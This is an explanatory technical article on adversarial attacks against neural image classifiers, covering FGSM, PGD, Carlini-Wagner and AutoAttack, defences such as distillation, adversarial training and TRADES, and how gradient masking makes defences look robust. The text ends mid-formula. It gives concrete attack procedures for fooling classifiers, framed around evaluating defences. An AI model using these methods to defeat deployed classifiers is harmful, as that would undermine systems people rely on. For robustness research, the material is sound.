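# Ensemble, autoencoder and gradient-based defences of image classifiers against white-box attacks, and how gradient masking makes them look robust

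## Adversarial images and white-box attacks

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "the digit 7". An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make the classifier mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tried, they found a mislabelled version that a person could hardly tell from the original.

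Researchers have since proposed many defences. Some combine several classifiers into an ensemble. Others first pass the image through an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) or another generative model to try to remove the adversarial change. Still others alter the gradient, which most attacks use to decide how to change the image. Many of these defences scored well at first but failed later, often because of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist near the original image but the gradient no longer leads to them. To judge such a defence, a reader needs to know what an attacker computes and what a robustness score measures.

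### From pixels to a gradient

A network receives an image x as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels makes 3,072 numbers. Layer after layer of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions turns them into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z(x). The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

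pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The probabilities are positive and sum to 1, and the classifier returns the most probable class. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network did on an image whose true class is y. It is L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigned to class y. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

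Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and the list of these rates is the gradient. An attacker runs the same algorithm but holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels. The result, ∇ₓL, has one entry per input number. A positive entry means that slightly brightening that value raises the loss, and a negative entry means that slightly darkening it does. Computing this gradient for all 3,072 inputs takes about as much computation as one training step on one image. The gradient describes the loss only for very small changes, so it may not point the right way at the edge of the attacker's budget.

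### How large a change, and on which images

Researchers usually define a "slight" change with a norm, which measures the length of the perturbation δ = x′ − x, and a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which is the maximum length allowed. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of ε lets every value in the image move by up to ε. For example, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets a pixel value stored as a whole number from 0 to 255 move by up to eight levels. Papers also write this budget as 0.031 or 8. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

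Three datasets dominate the literature. The l-infinity budget for MNIST is the one used for training and testing in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The budgets for the other two datasets are those used in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual budget |
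|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | l-infinity 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 32 × 32 | 10 | l-infinity 8/255, or l2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Larger colour photographs | 1,000 | l-infinity 4/255 |

The budget can be far larger on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white, and a person can still read a digit after its pixels change by 0.3. At 0.5, no classifier can do the task, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. If a paper reports high robust accuracy beyond that point, its attack is flawed.

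A small adversarial perturbation can harm a classifier more than much larger random noise. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Nobody claims that these norms capture what people see. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats. They keep the model because it is precise and because a classifier that fails against tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. Robustness to such changes carries over much less well. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 on CIFAR-10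 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot the altered images almost perfectly. That is a fair point about deployment, but an attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it as well, so the detection rates would have to be tested against such attackers, like any other defence.

### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a particular wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand. Because targeted attacks are harder, researchers usually test defences against untargeted attacks and often demonstrate new attack methods with targeted ones.

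In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that if the defence draws random numbers while it classifies, the attacker knows their distribution but not their values. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit images and see the resulting labels or probabilities. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes black-box attacks as more practical and justifies white-box analysis as a test against the worst case.

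White-box evaluations assume that the attacker knows how the defence works because security engineers have long assumed that a system's design will leak, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, but Carlini and colleagues ask that it be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

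A black-box attacker can also use a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on one model and applies them to another. This works because different networks tend to share mistakes, but its success varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues passed adversarial MNIST digits between six models, the error rate on the receiving model ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Transferred images are also an easier test of a defence than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened against attack. It classified 50.0% of images correctly when they attacked it directly, 64.2% when they built the examples on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they built them on a copy trained only on ordinary images.

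Knowing the defence helps an attacker only if they adapt the attack to it. A static attacker runs a standard attack unchanged. An adaptive attacker starts once the defence is fully specified, considers why the standard attack might fail against it, and changes the attack accordingly. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum. Adaptive evaluation can also miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of nearly all of them had already done some adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by using existing techniques more carefully.

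### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

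A small calculation shows why so crude a step does such damage. Take a classifier with a single linear score, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, which answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Let it have n = 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. To push a cat towards "dog", FGSM lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each input then contributes 0.0314 × 0.01 to the fall in the score, and all the contributions have the same sign:

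3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

Now move every input by the same 0.0314 but choose each direction by tossing a coin. The contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, and its typical size (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017

The two perturbations have the same length under both norms, but FGSM moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise typically does, and 55 is about the square root of 3,072. A cat image with a score of 0.5 drops to −0.46 after FGSM and stays very close to 0.5 after random noise. The gap widens with more pixels. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore reveals little about its behaviour under attack.

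For a linear model, FGSM does as much harm as any perturbation within the l-infinity budget can. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At a budget of 0.25, its error rose to 99%. They argued that common neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same step to work. At the same budget, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits.

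Researchers dispute how far that explanation holds. Many networks divide their input space into a large number of regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the target class's logit in a straight line from original images to their adversarial versions and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a function made of many short linear pieces can still rise steadily. The linear example is best taken as an explanation of why small changes add up. It does not reliably predict where a single step will land on a real network,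 so an attacker does better to check the gradient again along the way.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does just that. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it runs as follows for an l-infinity budget:

1. Choose a random starting image x₀ within ε of the original x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and take a small step of size α: x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)).
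3. Project the result back into the budget. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the nearest permitted value, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Then, if there is computing time left, restart from a new random image and keep whichever result fools the classifier.

For an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than the budget allows.

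On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that takes seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The steps total 14/255, more than the budget, so the search can cross part of the permitted region and still change direction. The random start keeps the search from depending on the gradient at the original image, which may be unhelpful.

PGD follows the gradient to increase the loss, so it can get stuck at a local maximum when a higher one is nearby. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly equal, without outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any other attack that uses only gradients. Their evidence comes from networks whose loss PGD could easily increase, so it does not extend to a defence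 that disrupts the gradient, where all 100,000 searches might fail.

### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and searched for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. In the l2 version the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where the first term is the squared length of the perturbation and f measures how far the attack still is from success:

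f(x′) = max( largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ )

With κ set to 0, f is positive while any other class scores higher than the target class t, and falls to zero once t matches the highest of them. After that, only the length term is left to minimise, so the optimiser shrinks the change to the image. A larger κ requires t to outscore every other class by a margin, which produces adversarial examples that transfer better to other models.

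The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the search reaches the target but changes the image more than necessary. The attacker therefore looks for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, and started from several random points to avoid poor local solutions. They also wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised over w, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 without clipping. Finally, they rounded the pixels to whole levels so that the result could be stored as an image.

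Using logits instead of probabilities in f mattered a good deal. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the best found perturbations about a third the size of those found by the worst, which was cross-entropy, then the most common choice. When a network is very confident, softmax pushes the probabilities close to 0 and 1, and the gradient nearly vanishes. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the adversarial example. The difference between logits keeps a usable gradient throughout the search.

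The logit loss also works inside PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps with the logit loss left 46.8% of images correctly classified, while 20 steps with cross-entropy left 45.8%. The choice of loss made little difference because that network had a usable gradient under either one.

### Training on attacks, and what a robustness score means

Defenders can use the same attacks for adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues state this as a min-max problem: choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over training images, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ]. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attacker produces. In practice, one runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of images,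 updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats. This multiplies the computation needed for training. Adversarial training is among the few defences that have kept part of their robustness under adaptive attack.

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy summarise any defence. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy should be the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, but Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators therefore run attacks and report the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried.

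Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy. Each adversarial example found proves that the classifier fails on that image, but an attack may miss others because it takes too few steps, uses the wrong loss or follows a misleading gradient. The measured accuracy can therefore be far too high, but it cannot be too low unless the test contains errors. Certified methods, which prove that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, give a lower bound, often well below the true value.

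Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than running any one of them, provided that the evaluator counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on 40 images out of 100 and a second succeeds on 30 others. Measured robust accuracy is then 30%, whereas the first attack alone would give 60%. AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that has become a common standard test, counts this way.

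A stronger attack can lower the bound on a model's robust accuracy without any change to the model. Mądry and colleagues attacked one trained MNIST network and found 95.6% robust accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the figure fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. These drops are modest compared with the one for defensive distillation, a method that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried.

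## Gradient masking: how a fragile model can defeat a gradient attack

A gradient attack may fail because there is no adversarial example within the budget, or because there are many but the gradient does not lead to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. The label stays the same as the pixels change, then switches suddenly, so there is no slope to follow. But an attacker can build adversarial examples on a smoothed version of the classifier, and these often fool the original too.

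*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) counts a gradient as masked if it is missing, too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended this. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that necessarily follows from how a defence is built. They distinguish shattered gradients (nonexistent or incorrect), stochastic gradients (random) and vanishing or exploding gradients. Masking can also arise during training, when a network with an ordinary design learns weights that make its gradient misleading.

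### Saturated outputs

The simplest cause is a very confident classifier. Take one with two classes, and let g be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one. The classifier is right when g is positive, and its decision boundary is the set of images where g is zero. Softmax gives the correct class the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), so the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

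∇ₓL = −(1 − p) · ∇ₓg

The attacker needs ∇ₓg to find which changes to the input close the gap between the logits. The factor 1 − p only scales this gradient. It is 0.5 at the decision boundary and about 0.000045 at a gap of 10. FGSM still works at that gap because it uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the gap to 1,000 and shrinks 1 − p to about 10^(−434). The smallest positive number that 64-bit arithmetic can represent is about 5 × 10^(−324), and the 32-bit limit is far higher, so the computer stores 1 − p as exactly zero. The gradient is then zero, as is its sign, so FGSM returns the original image. PGD's random start does not help unless it lands where the gap is much smaller (below about 104 in 32-bit arithmetic).

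The classifier is as easy to fool as before. Since 100g is zero exactly where g is zero, the decision boundary has not moved, every image keeps its label, and every adversarial example still works. An attacker can find these examples easily by lowering the logit gap directly, as with Carlini and Wagner's loss, whose gradient is now a hundred times larger.

### Staircases, randomness, loops and ripples

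A staircase function also produces zero gradients. Goodfellow considered a layer that rounds each pixel value up to one of 255 evenly spaced levels before an ordinary network classifies the image. The picture hardly changes, but the function is flat on every step, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp one fifth as wide as a step makes the function continuous, but the derivative is still zero at four fifths of all points. The CLEVER score estimates robustness without running an attack, but it relies on gradients sampled around an image, so it would still be high for such a network.

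Numerical error can spoil a gradient even when the function has no visible steps. In their 2020 study of adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues found a defence that passed its outputs through log(exp(y)). Mathematically, this operation leaves y unchanged, but it made the gradient unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

A defence that draws random numbers has a different gradient at each draw. Suppose that, for one pixel, the average gradient is +0.1 and single draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time, so FGSM moves nearly half of such pixels the wrong way. The average of 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time. Expectation over transformation (EOT), the standard attack on randomised defences, therefore averages the gradient over many draws.

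Very deep computation can make gradients vanish or explode because backpropagation multiplies the rates of change of successive layers. If a defence feeds its output back into itself 100 times and each pass halves a small change, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10^30. If each pass enlarges the change by half, the gradient grows by a factor of about 4 × 10^17. A tiny gradient here means that tiny changes to the image have little effect, but larger changes may still have a large effect. For example, if a loop pulls every image towards one of a few clean prototypes, its output can be almost constant around each image and still switch abruptly from one prototype to another.

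Finally, a gradient can be exact, stable and of normal size but valid only in a very small neighbourhood. Suppose the loss along some direction is L(t) = t − 0.02 · sin(100t), where t = 0 is the original image and t = 1 is the edge of the budget. The loss rises from 0 to about 1, so the attacker should move forward. But the sine term, a ripple only 0.02 high, makes the slope at t = 0 equal to 1 − 2 = −1, so a single gradient step goes backwards. Adversarial training with a single-step attack can produce this kind of sharp curvature around images.

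### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a real case of saturation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to smooth the network so that small changes to the image would have less effect on the output. Their method adds a temperature T to the softmax, which then works on z/T instead of z, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

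1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image, for example 80% "seven" and 20% "one".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Their attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, now almost always failed on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. They also found that the gradient had shrunk by a factor of up to 10^30, and they attributed the robustness to this.

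Defensive distillation made gradient attacks fail by inflating the network's logits, without making the network robust. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large to reach the same probabilities. At test time the logits are still large but are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. In most cases the probabilities of the wrong classes rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradient.

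In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired the original attack by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient and making two other minor changes. On MNIST, the modified attack made the distilled network assign a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. There is no sign in these results that distillation helped, though Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

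Their later attack on the logits needed somewhat larger changes after distillation. The average l2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and, by a larger proportion, from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but the attack still succeeded on every image. The temperature experiments are stronger evidence of masking. With the original attack, success on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, as if raising the temperature strengthened the defence. With the logit attack, temperature was almost uncorrelated with the size of the smallest change found (−0.05).

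Saturation does not fully explain why FGSM fails against distilled networks, because the attack kept failing even after the attacker divided the logits by T. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. But FGSM perturbations that fool a distilled network do exist. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and McDaniel trained an undistilled substitute to imitate the distilled network's predictions. FGSM examples built on the substitute fooled the distilled network at every temperature tested.

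### Training against a single step

Adversarial training takes much less compute with a one-step attack such as FGSM than with PGD, which made the one-step version attractive for ImageNet. But *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a flaw in it. The weights θ determine both the gradient used to produce the altered image x_FGSM and how the network classifies that image. Training can therefore lower the loss L(θ, x_FGSM) either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface near each image so that FGSM produces a harmless perturbation.

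Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on ImageNet for an earlier study, using a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class. They compared it with an ordinary Inception v3 at a budget of 16/256. One of their attacks spends half the budget on a random step, to escape the curved region around the image, and the other half on a single gradient step. These are the error rates:

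| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The network seemed almost immune to the attack used in training, but taking one random step before the attack raised its error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The random step raised the error more than an additional gradient step did, so the gradient at the original image was a worse direction to follow than a random one. For a second network, Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps were more effective, causing 41.6% error compared with 37.5% for a random step followed by a gradient step.

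The trained network's gradient had not vanished, since its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, but it pointed the wrong way. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. One-step examples built on the trained network were also weaker against other networks, causing 31.1% error on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. So besides learning to recognise strong perturbations, the network had changed so that its own gradient produced weak ones.

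Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so training cannot weaken these examples. Despite the name, only one network classifies images at test time. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst error under the transferred attacks they tried fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while clean error rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. The gradient also became more useful to an attacker, and the attack with two gradient steps once again beat the version with a random step.

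Training on several models' attacks did not protect the network against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows its weights. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative attacks and the random step attack caused about as much error as before. They presented the method as a defence against black-box attacks, and their results support only that, so it is a mistake to cite it as evidence of white-box robustness.

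### Catastrophic overfitting

Putting the random step into the training attack did not fix one-step training when Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST. Their network classified more than 90% of images correctly under that attack but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got one-step training to work by using a random start and a suitable step size. They attributed earlier failures to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to 0%, even on the training images. This happens with no random start, too large a step, or some choices of training length and learning rate (the size of each weight update). The network overfits to the one-step attack used in training rather than memorising the training images.

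Anyone who monitors only the training attack can easily miss the collapse, because accuracy under that attack goes up. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a CIFAR-10 run at 8/255 in which the collapse came around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images just as accuracy under ten steps of PGD collapsed. The paper also reports the problem with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, so it is not limited to FGSM.

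A random start may only postpone the collapse. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 failed around epoch 30, and a version with a random start failed around epoch 180. A short training run can therefore end before the collapse. Wong and colleagues suggest checking accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping when it drops, so as to keep an earlier, partly robust network.

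Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features shared by several classes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the failure to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. On this view, the one-step perturbation itself helps the network identify the class, which would explain why accuracy under FGSM rises. But Zhao and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the field still lacked a systematic explanation.

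### Breaking the gradient on purpose

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) propose a defence explicitly designed to break the gradient. A standard network uses an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and passes positive ones on, so its output changes smoothly except for a kink at zero. Their replacement keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets all others to zero. With k = 1, the values (3.00, 2.99, 1.00) become (3.00, 0, 0). If the second value rises by 0.02, the output becomes (0, 3.01, 0). In a network with many such layers, tiny changes to the image switch different units on and off, which makes the logits jump.

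"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" reported that k-winners-take-all networks were more robust than ordinary ones under every white-box attack tested. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, their reported accuracy under attack was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined both networks in 2020. They first increased PGD from the original 40 steps to 400, and found that the loss fluctuated wildly and that adversarial examples turned up apparently by chance. They then plotted the loss near an image and saw that, within a change of 0.1% to the input, it repeatedly stayed roughly flat and then jumped, so the gradient reflected only the slope of one small plateau and not the jumps at its edge.

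So they estimated the slope over a wider region. At each of 100 steps, they averaged over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, with noise about as large as the budget, which smoothed out the jumps and left the overall direction. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack takes about two million evaluations per image, which is a lot for an attacker but practical for an evaluator who needs to test a few hundred images.

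The second figure is more damaging because adversarial training alone usually keeps a good part of its robustness on CIFAR-10, but with k-winners-take-all it kept almost none. Adversarial training depends on an attack that finds real weaknesses, and the broken gradient had made the attack used in training ineffective too.

Xiao and colleagues had also tried transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box test. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because in their experience even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore cannot refute a claim that robust accuracy is about 50% or lower.

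### Masking that nobody intended

Standard training methods used for other reasons can also mask gradients. Label smoothing replaces the target "100% cat" with a slightly less certain one, and several popular defences include it to smooth the loss. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that it can mask gradients and inflate robustness estimates. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) reports masking with a training method designed to protect the privacy of the training data.

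The case of TRADES is more worrying, because TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training and trains against a multi-step attack. Its loss has two parts:

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · (largest difference between the outputs for the clean and the perturbed image)

The difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets how much it counts. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255. They used identical settings and changed only the random seed. Two of the runs came out as follows:

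| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, uses no gradient. The unstable network looks better than the other on clean accuracy and PGD, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Researchers often use a short PGD attack to choose which version of a network to keep, so they could easily pick the masked one.

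Li and colleagues called a run unstable when accuracy under PGD exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 percentage points. At β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size (the number of images per weight update) they tried. At β = 3, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven with 256 and none with 512. At β = 6, one run was unstable with batches of 128 and none with the larger batches. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at higher values.

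Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, though people usually lower it during training. When Li and colleagues lowered it, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. No run at β = 3 or 6 was unstable. This finding is a reason to check each trained TRADES network with a gradient-free attack, but it does not show that published TRADES results are generally wrong.

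The mechanism resembles catastrophic overfitting, even though the training attack took ten steps. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones. The loss surface had become jagged, and PGD no longer converged on an effective perturbation. Some runs recovered by themselves after a large weight update. To imitate this recovery, Li and colleagues measured how far PGD was from converging in each epoch. When the value was too high, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. For the seeds that had been unstable, this change raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, compared with 20.1% for regular runs.

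## Running the standard attacks and recognising masked gradients

The unstable TRADES runs show that an evaluator has to attack the classifier and also check whether the attack worked. Both tasks require a precise statement of what the defence is supposed to withstand.

### Stating the claim

A robustness figure can be tested only if it comes with a dataset, a norm, a perturbation budget and a description of what the attacker knows. A testable claim would be that 57% of CIFAR-10 test images keep their correct label under every l-infinity change of up to 8/255 chosen by an attacker who knows the weights and the defence but not its random draws. If the defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, the claim must also include a limit on how many clean images it may reject, because a detector that rejects every image stops every attack.

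Changing only the attack budget can reverse the conclusion about whether a network is robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, adversarially trained a small network at an l-infinity budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The network's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 73.0% at that budget and 8.4% at 0.2.

Carlini and colleagues published evaluation guidelines in 2019, but these have not been enough to prevent faulty evaluations. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, note that the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all appeared after the guidelines. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that evaluations could go wrong even when researchers tried to follow the guidelines. They blamed the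 need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence, and built AutoAttack to avoid this tuning.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD, a boundary attack and a random search. Their settings are fixed, so the evaluator supplies only the model, the images, the norm and ε.

Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout. If the step is too large, the search jumps back and forth over good points, and if it is too small, the search never gets far. Auto-PGD adjusts the step as it goes:

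1. Start with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range.
2. Make each move from three quarters of the new gradient step and one quarter of the previous move, so that the search keeps some momentum.
3. Review progress at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the best loss has not improved since then, unless the last checkpoint had already halved the step.
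4. After each halving, return to the best image found so far and continue from there.

The search explores widely at first, then refines the best result it has found. Croce and Hein compared it with six hand-set versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. On average, Auto-PGD left 54.0% of images correctly classified, compared with 54.8% for the best single setting of ordinary PGD.

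Changing the loss mattered more. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest logit among the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

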